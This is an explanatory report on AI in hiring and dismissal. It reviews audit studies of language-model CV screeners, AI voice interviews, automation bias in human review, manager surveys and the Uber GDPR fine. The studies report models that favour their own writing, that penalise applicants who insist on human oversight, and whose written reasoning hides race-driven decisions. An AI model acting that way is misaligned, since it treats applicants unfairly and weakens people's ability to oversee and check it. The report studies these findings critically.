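To test a screener for discrimination, researchers give it two CVs that are identical except for one feature, such as the name, so any difference in outcome can't come from qualifications. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan tried this on human employers in Boston and Chicago, and reported in 2004 that CVs with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

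Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They created 24,024 pairs of fictional applicants for about 6,000 real US job postings. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer an applicant a phone interview.

The oldest model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023. In most pairs it gave both applicants the same answer, and those pairs cancel out. In 953 pairs only the applicant with the White name got a yes, and in 443 only the applicant with the Black name did. The gap between the two selection rates is therefore:

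(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

If names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs would divide about evenly. Chance alone would almost never produce a division this lopsided.

Gao and colleagues point out that this gap is larger than the 1.6 points that a field experiment found among human employers at 108 of the largest US companies. But GPT-3.5-turbo invited 91% of applicants, so those with White names received only about 2% more invitations than those with Black names, compared with 50% more in Boston and Chicago. The gap looks worse when measured by rejections, because the model rejected applicants with Black names about a quarter more often.

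### Gaps in both directions

The newer models did not show this pattern. The table shows the gaps for seven of the 14 models, in percentage points. A positive gap means the model favoured White names or men, and gaps in brackets are too small to distinguish from zero.

| Model | Released | Said yes to (race test) | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
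| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Ten of the 12 that also completed the gender test favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers trained the later models to avoid the old bias and overcorrected. The figures are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not vary the training. The claim that the bias reversed also rests on a single model from 2023.

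The exact sizes of the effects may be unreliable, because GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the instructions were the same and the applicants were similar. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

A preference for women is common in other tests too, but not universal. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, cites Sivakaminathan and Musi, who found that job postings in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and that ChatGPT's assessments of applicants showed the same slant. The wording of a firm's job advert could therefore bias a screener's results.

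An average gap of zero can also hide important gaps. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a partly automated public employment service. The overall figures looked equal, but disparities appeared by salary and age, and for combinations of characteristics. The records date from 2017 to 2022, before firms could screen with current language models.

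### When the vacancy looks real

Gao's prompts contained only a job title, a company name, a place and a date. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested prompts that looked more like a real vacancy. They used real CVs from information technology, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With little other context, this instruction nearly eliminated the gaps.

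Adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page led to gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, always in favour of Black and female applicants. With text about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed racial gaps of 6–9%. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

The gap disappeared when Karvonen and Marks asked the models to reason before deciding, but it returned when they also told the models to let only the top 10% of candidates through. A firm that tests its screener and later tells it to be more selective might therefore be relying on a test that no longer applies.

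Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it would not have revealed the problem. Deleting names does not fully solve the problem, because the models also favoured anonymous CVs that listed membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college. A correction aimed only at race removed most of this preference, which suggests that the models were responding mainly to race rather than to other things a college can signal, such as prestige.

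That correction changes the model's internal activity. Karvonen and Marks compared this activity on texts that differed only in race or gender, and found a direction in the model's internal numbers for each attribute. While the model read a CV, their software moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The gaps fell below 2.5%, and the models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a model from a vendor usually doesn't have.

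These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025 and left out detailed job descriptions, so the gaps may not be the same size in a screener bought today. The instability is the more useful finding, because it means the managing director would need to test the firm's screener with the firm's own adverts and instructions, and repeat the test whenever either changed.

### CVs that a model wrote

Applicants also use language models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether a model screening CVs prefers those it wrote itself. Seven models each produced their own versions of 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common, and the models then judged the results.

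Most of the models strongly preferred their own version of a CV to the human-written one, even after the researchers controlled for the quality of the content. On the researchers' measure, the bias against human-written CVs ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

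"Self-preference" may be too narrow a name for this. GPT-4o showed one of the strongest biases against human writing but did not consistently prefer its own CVs to those of other models, which looks more like a general preference for machine-polished prose. DeepSeek-V3 did prefer its own CVs to those of some other models. Any AI tool would help an applicant if the preference is general, but under true self-preference she would have to guess which model the employer uses.

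Human employers may also favour polished CVs. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles and others in which applicants who had algorithmic help writing their CVs were more likely to be hired. Instructing the screening model to ignore who or what wrote a CV, or adding the votes of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. All seven models are now old, and their successors may not have the same biases to the same degree.

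### Applicants who doubt AI

A screener could also respond to an applicant's opinions. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, tested whether models favour people who express trust in AI. GPT-4o rewrote the introductions of 566 real CVs in four ways and left the qualifications alone:

- The trusting version expresses confidence in AI and supports wider automation.
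- The sceptical version shows knowledge of AI but insists on verification and human oversight.
- The neutral version treats AI as an ordinary tool for tasks such as drafting.
- The generalist version never mentions AI.

Seven models then chose between two versions of the same CV, reading each pair in both orders. The sceptical version lost all 21 match-ups, one against each of the three other versions for each of the seven models. When GPT-4o chose, the trusting version beat the sceptical one by 81 points (wins minus losses, as a percentage of all comparisons). GPT-4o wrote all four versions, so a preference for machine-written text cannot explain the result.

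Expressing trust in AI did not reliably help applicants. Compared with the neutral version, the trusting version gained 37 points with GPT-4o but lost 34 with Gemini 3 Flash. The models mostly penalised doubt about AI, and they usually favoured applicants who mentioned AI over those who did not. GPT-4o showed this preference even for chefs and fitness workers, whose jobs have little to do with AI.

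Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this preference is sometimes fair, because interest in new tools may be a sign of adaptability. But the sceptic may well be the better candidate if the new warehouse supervisor will have to check the staffing agent's rotas.

The effect also shrank greatly when the models compared different people instead of two versions of one person. Qualifications usually decided the choice. GPT-4o's score for trusting over sceptical applicants fell from 81 to about 6, and the seven models' scores ranged from about 1 to 19. With a score of 6, and ties split evenly, a trusting applicant would be chosen over a sceptical one about 53 times in 100. The effect would be somewhat larger at a firm that shortlists only a few of its many applicants.

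Mao and colleagues tried to stop applicants' attitudes to AI from affecting the model's choices. They had it score skills, impact and professionalism, and record the attitude to AI in a separate field that did not count towards the score. This cut GPT-4o's preference for trusting over generalist CVs from 81 to 14, but raised its preference for generalist over sceptical CVs from 13 to 63, so sceptical applicants gained little. An instruction to ignore opinions about AI also changed the pattern of preferences without removing it.

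### From the shortlist to the boardroom

The second half of the study tests whether managers hand more decisions to AI, with less scrutiny, when screening leaves a firm with fewer sceptics. Mao and colleagues simulated company boards. Each board had five members, all played by GPT-4o with the same attitude to AI, and decided by majority vote.

The boards considered 77 invented proposals, each labelled once as a person's work and once as an AI's. About half would hand executive decisions to AI agents, and the rest would make ordinary changes to operations. Some proposals were sound, while others contained one fatal flaw that a careful reader could find in the text, such as a breach of regulations or an arithmetical contradiction. The table shows how often each board approved the proposals, averaged over the two labels.

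| Board | Sound proposals | Flawed proposals to delegate to AI | Flawed ordinary proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 100% | 72% |
| Neutral | 100% | 95% | 58% |
| Generalist | 97.5% | 55% | 47% |
| Sceptical | 97.5% | 13% | 17% |

In the simulation, boards that trusted AI approved flawed proposals to delegate more to it. Neutral boards did nearly the same, which matters because the screeners penalised sceptics much more reliably than neutral applicants. Sceptical boards rejected most of the bad proposals without turning against good ones.

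However, the percentages imply only 19 flawed proposals for delegation. The result also follows partly from the prompts. The trusting members had instructions to regard AI as the key to efficiency and human judgement as often slow or biased, while the sceptical members had instructions to favour manual verification, so it is unsurprising that the sceptical members checked more carefully. The prompts explain less well why trusting boards also approved so many flawed proposals unrelated to AI.

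For a real firm to end up with a board like these, applicants would also have to state their views on AI in their CVs, the screener's small preference would have to persist through interviews and human choices, and the people it favoured would have to reach positions where they decide on delegation. Firms rarely pick directors by running CVs through a screener. In the simulation, all five board members shared the same attitude, whereas real boards contain people who disagree, and one sceptic who spots the arithmetical contradiction can point it out to the others.

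No real managers took part, so the study can't show that people who trust AI read proposals as carelessly as GPT-4o does when it plays them. Mao and colleagues call for mixed boards and comparison with human subjects. Several models from 2025 and earlier penalised sceptical CVs in tests, but the claim that this would lead a firm to delegate recklessly is still a hypothesis.

### Recruiters who choose almost at random

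These faults matter less if human recruiters choose badly too. *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, 2025), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, compared 277 freelance recruiters in Ecuador with teams of AI recruiters running on GPT-4o-mini. Each recruiter considered ten vacancies and referred one of two applicants for each. The two applicants had roughly equal education and experience, but in most pairs they differed in gender, sexual orientation or whether they came from Venezuela.

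The AI team called "Robots" received only the task. "Avatars" were also told to imitate the background of a particular human recruiter. "Clones" were told to do the same, but saw only the parts of the application that this recruiter had opened. A fourth team tossed a coin.

The researchers then worked out a consensus AI choice for each pair and estimated how strongly each recruiter tended to agree with it. They used the kind of statistical model that examiners use to score pupils who answered different questions, treating the consensus AI choice as the right answer. Robots scored 1.77 standard deviations of the human scores above the average human, Avatars 1.53 and Clones 0.80, while the coin-tossers scored only 0.30 below. A mixture of 89% coin-tossers and 11% Robots matched the human scores best.

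The study compared the recruiters' choices with the AI's own preference, so a recruiter who followed a sensible rule unrelated to the AI's would also appear to choose at random. And because the researchers had matched the applicants, there was often no better candidate to find. Abril and colleagues argue that random choice is fair in that situation, since each applicant gets an even chance. A consistent model would turn down the same person every time she applied.

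Nobody was hired, so the experiment does not show whether the AI or the human recruiters pick better workers. The AI's choices came much closer to the recruiters' when it saw only what the recruiter had opened than when it imitated the recruiter's background. Part of the disagreement therefore probably comes from recruiters not reading the whole application.

### AI interviews with 70,000 applicants

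The best evidence in favour of using AI in hiring comes from an experiment with applicants for real jobs. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the experiment, which was run with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

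The AI agent told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI, and it followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer. Luna, by contrast, interviewed applicants and chose whom to hire.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. These figures include the 5% who ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI and the 7% whose calls had technical faults.

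The increase in offers alone proves little, since more offers will normally lead to more starts. But among people who accepted an offer, those whom the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later. If recruiters had simply lowered their standards, the extra hires should have dropped out sooner. The revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also reports that the hires' productivity did not decline.

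The AI interviews covered slightly more of the required topics than the human ones, and applicants' answers contained more of what recruiters look for. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to conduct worse interviews. In a survey of applicants, 3.30% reported gender discrimination after an AI interview, compared with 5.98% after a human one, but only 14% of those invited completed the survey.

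When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. The AI agent called anyone who didn't choose in time and explained how it worked before asking for a decision, which may have raised that share. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI.

Recruiters judged the interviews they had conducted themselves as well as those the AI had conducted. They knew which were which, and they gave the AI's interviews higher marks than their own. Part of the gain might therefore come from having someone other than the interviewer judge the interview, which a firm could also do with two people. Having one recruiter judge another's interviews would test this.

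*Better Together* (2025) describes another way to isolate what the interview contributes. Researchers invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to an AI interview, and varied what recruiters saw about the 1,108 who completed one. Many of the other applicants, roughly three-quarters of the total, might have skipped a human interview too, but a firm that makes an AI interview compulsory should check which applicants it loses at that stage.

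The Philippine experiment followed a plan registered in advance, and the recruitment firm had no say in the analysis, but Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as the firm's chief AI economist after the study ended. The savings are less clear than the improvement in results, because eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human-led ones.

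In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that voice AI currently suits structured jobs with many vacancies. A 500-person firm might hire a warehouse supervisor only once every few years, so even if it copied the whole procedure, it would make too few of these hires to learn whether the AI interviews helped.

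## Does human review catch wrong decisions?

The recruiters in the Philippine experiment made the final decision on every applicant, including those the AI had interviewed. This is human review, in which a person examines an automated decision and can change it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the safeguard every legal regime relies on, so it is important to know when it works.

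### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a warehouse manager has to approve the dismissal of the packer who cannot reach his 6 a.m. shift by bus. The agent sends her the letter, the attendance log and the assessment, all of which it produced itself. She is likely to discover the problem only under these conditions:

- She has time to do more than read the letter.
- She has evidence that did not come from the agent, such as the packer's own account.
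- She knows enough about rotas, and about the agent's usual mistakes, to ask when the lateness began.
- She has the authority to stop the dismissal.
- She pays no penalty for stopping it, such as a missed target for closing cases.

Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit*, a guide from a team in the UK Cabinet Office, lists expertise, time and authority as the conditions for effective oversight. In its example, a hiring manager called Sarah must check an AI tool's scores for job applications before she shortlists anyone. Her training was optional. The tool gives a short reason for each score. Sarah follows the rule, but she compares the scores only with the tool's own reasons. Both sound plausible, and she changes nothing. She trusts the tool partly because her employer provided it, and she doesn't ask a second assessor to look.

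*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that training should include cases the system is known to have got wrong, and that overruling the system should not harm a reviewer's career. Reviewers should also see how confident the system is and what its limits are. That would help them decide which decisions to examine, but the confidence figure also comes from the system, and the warehouse manager would not have learned about the bus from it.

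### Reasonable trust and automation bias

A manager who accepts most of the agent's recommendations may be acting sensibly. If the agent is right in 98 cases out of 100 and she is right in 90 when she judges alone, she would make more mistakes by following her hunches. Her trust is reasonable if it matches the system's reliability and she sets it aside when she has specific evidence against a recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence speaks against it. The manager shows it if she has read the packer's email about the bus and still approves the letter because the agent recommended it.

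Before testing AI models, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research on people and distinguishes two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem that the system did not flag. A recruiter who reads only the agent's top 20 applications can't notice that the night-shift team lead is missing from them.

People can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how often cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the general public followed wrong advice (automation bias) and rejected correct advice (algorithm aversion). The public showed automation bias in 9.0% of decisions and the cadets in 3.9%, but the cadets were not similarly better at accepting correct advice. Training reviewers to be suspicious may therefore not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

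If recruiters approve 97% of an agent's decisions, the agent could be good or the recruiters could be inattentive, so a firm cannot measure automation bias by counting how often they agree with it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a stricter measure in which researchers record a person's own judgement, show them wrong advice, and count how often they abandon a correct answer.

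Expertise makes reviewers less likely to accept an AI's wrong suggestions, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These specialists were doing their own job and could see the images, whereas a manager reviewing a dismissal often has only a summary.

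Wrong advice may mislead reviewers even when it doesn't come from a machine. The same paper cites an experiment by Gaube and others, who gave people advice written by humans and labelled some of it as an AI's. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. A second manager who sees a colleague's verdict before reading the file could be misled just as easily.

### Two thousand wrong flags

Suppose a company with 100,000 workers uses a system to find expenses fraud, and 500 of the workers are committing it. The system catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the honest workers:

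- Correct flags: 0.95 × 500 = 475
- Wrong flags: 0.02 × 99,500 = 1,990
- All flags: 475 + 1,990 = 2,465

Only 19% of the flagged workers have done anything wrong, because honest workers vastly outnumber dishonest ones. A reviewer who has heard that the system wrongly flags only 2% of honest workers might assume that a flagged worker is 98% likely to be guilty. She would trust the flags far too much, even if she considered all the evidence in the file.

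At three minutes per flag, review takes one full-time reviewer about 123 hours, or three weeks. Suppose the reviewers uphold every correct flag and overturn half of the wrong ones, and the company dismisses everyone whose flag they uphold. It then dismisses 475 guilty workers and 995 innocent ones, so about two-thirds of the dismissed workers are innocent. The table shows how the result depends on the reviewers.

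| Wrong flags overturned | Innocent workers dismissed | Share of all dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,990 | 81% |
| 50% | 995 | 68% |
| 76% | 478 | 50% |
| 90% | 199 | 30% |
| 99% | 20 | 4% |

Reviewers would have to overturn about three-quarters of the wrong flags to make a dismissed worker as likely to be guilty as innocent. Three minutes per flag might be enough to spot a duplicated receipt, but not to hear the worker's explanation. One reviewer spending an hour on each flag would need more than a year. Review also can't catch the 25 guilty workers whom the system missed, because their files never reach a reviewer.

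A more accurate system would cause fewer wrong dismissals, but its remaining mistakes could be harder for reviewers to catch. If the system wrongly flagged 0.2% of honest workers instead of 2%, about 70% of its flags would be correct. Reviewers would then have good reason to trust it more, and might look less carefully at the 199 people it still wrongly accused.

### People choosing applicants with a biased AI

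Reviewers may catch fewer than the assumed half of errors when the error is a subtle preference. Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether people correct a biased AI's hiring advice (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025). They analysed choices by 528 people recruited online, across 16 jobs from nurse practitioner to housekeeper.

In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three applicants to interview. Two of the applicants were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In every remaining round, the participant had therefore picked two applicants from one group and one from the other.

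Participants had no AI advice in their first round. In the other three, a simulated AI gave neutral, moderately biased or completely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on how often three real language models preferred White applicants, and some participants saw the same bias in reverse. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| AI's advice | AI favoured White applicants | People favoured White applicants |
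|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Complete bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Complete bias towards non-White applicants | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices showed almost the same bias. When it recommended only one group, they resisted a little but still usually followed it. Without the AI, they treated the groups about equally in these jobs, so the AI introduced a bias that their review did not remove.

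The set-up made the AI's bias hard to resist, though. The applicants were equally good, so in any single round it was reasonable to accept the AI's suggestion as a tie-breaker. The harm appears only in the pattern across many choices, and each participant saw each level of bias only once. A recruiter who handles hundreds of applications and sees the totals has a better chance of noticing that pattern. Most participants were not professional recruiters, although previous hiring experience made no clear difference to the results.

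Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor could still be influenced by them. Their chance of favouring White applicants for a well-paid job fell by 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-White applicants. A recruiter saying that she ignores the AI's ranking is therefore weak evidence that she does.

### What makes reviewers disagree more

Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing applicants. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in unconscious-bias training. Taking it first shifted choices by about 13% against the usual stereotypes, for example towards Black and Hispanic applicants for well-paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. A shift in which applicants people favoured also does not establish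 that the test made anyone less dependent on the AI.

A more direct remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance. It would also preserve the even-handed choices that Wilson's participants made in their first round. But a recruiter would then have to read all 400 applications for the supervisor's job herself, which the firm bought the agent to avoid. She could instead do this for only a sample of the applications.

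Explanations don't always help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the task alone. A recruiter can easily check "Rejected because she has no forklift licence" against a CV, but checking "Rejected because her experience is mostly junior" would require assessing the team lead's career from scratch.

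The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Managers will probably approve more dismissals if the firm's software lets them approve with one click but requires a written justification to refuse.

Blame can have a similar effect. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied judges who received an algorithm's bail recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. She argues that the results fit a change in incentives, because a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's recommendation bears less of the blame if the release goes wrong. Similarly, a recruiter can blame the agent for a bad hire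 if he approved its choice, but not if he overruled it.

### When work arrives faster than reviewers can read

Delegating to an AI system often increases the amount of work that needs review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, as measured by the number of pull requests. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

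The company reached its target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of pull requests. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them had risen to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

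The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that each reviewer's capacity for careful work stayed about the same, and that reviewers approved most of the extra pull requests quickly. Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but nobody can tell from the records.

The thinner review caused no obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. They also describe one company that was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it. Developers elsewhere report similar pressure. Respondents to the survey in *Level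 Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI-assisted writing adds to the review burden, which can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review.

The finding about volume probably applies to recruitment, where an agent can assess 400 applications in the time a recruiter needs for a few. It applies less well to dismissals, because a firm of 500 people may dismiss only a handful of employees a year. Its managers should have time to examine each case properly, unless the agent starts to propose many more dismissals.

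The reassuring finding about quality applies less well to hiring and firing. Software engineers run automatic tests and can reverse a faulty change once they discover it. A firm has no such test to show that it has rejected the wrong applicant, and an employee who wins her job back has still lost months of wages and perhaps her home. If human review fell as much in a personnel department, complaints could therefore stay flat for a long time while decisions got worse.

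### Managers who say they skip review

Some managers appear to skip human review. *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,000 US managers at companies with more than 500 employees. It found that 59% use AI to help decide whom to lay off, and that 43% have let AI make such a decision without human review at least occasionally, including 17% who do so often or all the time.

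News reports differ on whom the 43% describes. IBTimes UK's *AI Now Decides Who Gets Fired at Major US Firms* (2026) applies it only to managers who use AI for layoffs, which would make it about 25% of the whole sample. The figure probably describes all 1,000 respondents, because another 57% said they never let AI decide alone and the two groups add up to 100%. HR Dive, a trade publication, also reads it this way. If only the 59% of respondents who use AI for layoffs could have let it decide one alone, about 73% of them (43 out of 59) have done so.

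Both figures cover only managers who already used AI to help make decisions about their staff, so they do not describe US managers in general. ResumeTemplates.com, a CV template company, commissioned the survey through the online platform Pollfish. The answers are self-reported, and a manager may not know whether the personnel department or a lawyer checked a decision afterwards. A note from the law firm Proskauer, *Survey of Managers Highlights The Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), reports a comparable result from a survey of 1,342 managers for another CV company, ResumeBuilder.com, in which 20% let AI make decisions about staff without human input often or all the time. These two company surveys used similar methods and suggest that the practice exists, but they do not provide a reliable estimate of how common it is.

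Willingness to intervene is not enough, because managers have to examine a recommendation before they can disagree with it. Of the managers surveyed, 91% said they would override a layoff recommendation they disagreed with. But among those very confident in AI's layoff decisions, 80% let it run unsupervised at least occasionally, compared with 3% of those with no confidence. That confidence may not rest on evidence, since 58% of all respondents could not confirm that anyone had tested the AI for bias.

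### The case for keeping reviewers

Even poor review can be worth the time it takes. Although reviewers in the fraud example missed half of the wrong flags, their 123 hours of work still saved 995 innocent people from dismissal, at about seven and a half minutes each. But the company may then wrongly treat the remaining 1,470 dismissals as sound because a person approved them.

This argument assumes that reviewers overturn wrong decisions more often than right ones, which is not always true. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied US judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. A court never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, just as an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have worked, so the researchers developed new statistical methods to compare the judges with the algorithm. They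 found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

The Cabinet Office toolkit misreads this study when it cites it for the claim that 90% of human overrides introduced more bias. The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides, and it describes how their overrides compared with the algorithm. The misreading also hides the study's most encouraging result, which is that the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Some people therefore do know things that the algorithm does not. The difference between judges suggests that a firm should care who reviews its decisions as well as whether anyone does.

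Recruiters can also improve fairness. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters searching a CV database by hand, automatic matching, and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from the AI alone, and more deliberation led to fairer results. But recruiters who search for themselves form their own view of the candidates, whereas those given a finished ranking may simply adopt it, as Wilson's participants did.

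A reviewer can also speak to the person concerned. The warehouse manager could ring the packer before she approves the letter, ask why he started arriving late for work in April, and hear about the bus.

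## Who is legally answerable for an automated hiring or dismissal?

Suppose the warehouse manager doesn't ring the packer, and approves his dismissal after a minute. The packer takes the letter to a lawyer, who works out that the agent put him on a shift he couldn't reach on time by bus and then marked him late. He has a good case, but a court can't fine an AI system or order it to pay lost wages. Responsibility has to fall on the firm, the vendor that supplied the agent, or the manager who approved the letter.

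The managing director, the vendor and the manager can each blame another, and all three could be telling the truth. The managing director can say that she bought a product the vendor advertised for office work and had a manager check every dismissal. The vendor can say that it sold a general assistant, and that the firm wrote the instruction and gave it access to the staff records. The manager can say that there was a pile of letters to approve that afternoon and that nothing in the file mentioned a bus.

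In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap. He argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does if neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted it. Employment law mostly avoids the problem by holding the employer liable for a dismissal regardless of who or what prepared it, which is why Andon Labs remained answerable for Luna's staff. But the packer can only use that rule if he finds out how the firm reached its decision. Inside the firm, the manager may still take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in her position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

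### How Uber's software cut off drivers

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions about workers involved a much simpler system than the firm's agent. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber about €825 million in a decision dated 17 August 2026. It is the second-largest fine under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), behind Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta for transferring data to the United States.

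Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how customers rated them. It suspended accounts for suspected fraud when it detected what looked like an unnecessary detour to raise the fare, or a trip accepted with no intention of completing it. It also suspended drivers whose ratings fell too low and, according to the authority, removed them permanently if their ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn through Uber without an account. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the authority's announcement that there was "no human assessment" at this point.

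The case began in France in 2020, when a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection regulator. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in Amsterdam.

The authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects, and had not told drivers enough about how it made those decisions. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) identifies the information duties as Articles 13 and 14. But *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, an analysis by the compliance company Kaamel, notes that the authority's announcement cites no articles for those duties and that the full decision had not yet been published. The announcement also doesn't say whether Uber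 relied on any of the exceptions to the ban.

Uber disputes the most serious finding. It told Reuters that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. If Uber proves the first point on appeal, the remaining question will be whether the short loss of income from a temporary suspension is serious enough for the ban to apply. The CNIL describes that loss as serious because a driver with a blocked account can't work.

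Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. If that year was typical of the five years, the fine comes to about €1.3 million for each driver removed over ratings. But Uber's count excludes drivers the software suspended on suspicion of fraud, and the authority has published no count. The authority based the fine on Uber's size. PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, calculates that the fine equals about 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4%.

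The authority says Uber has since stopped the practice. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a November note from the law firm Mills & Reeve, confirms that Uber has appealed. The appeal could well change the result. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines issued by regulators had been annulled by courts or was still being contested by companies.

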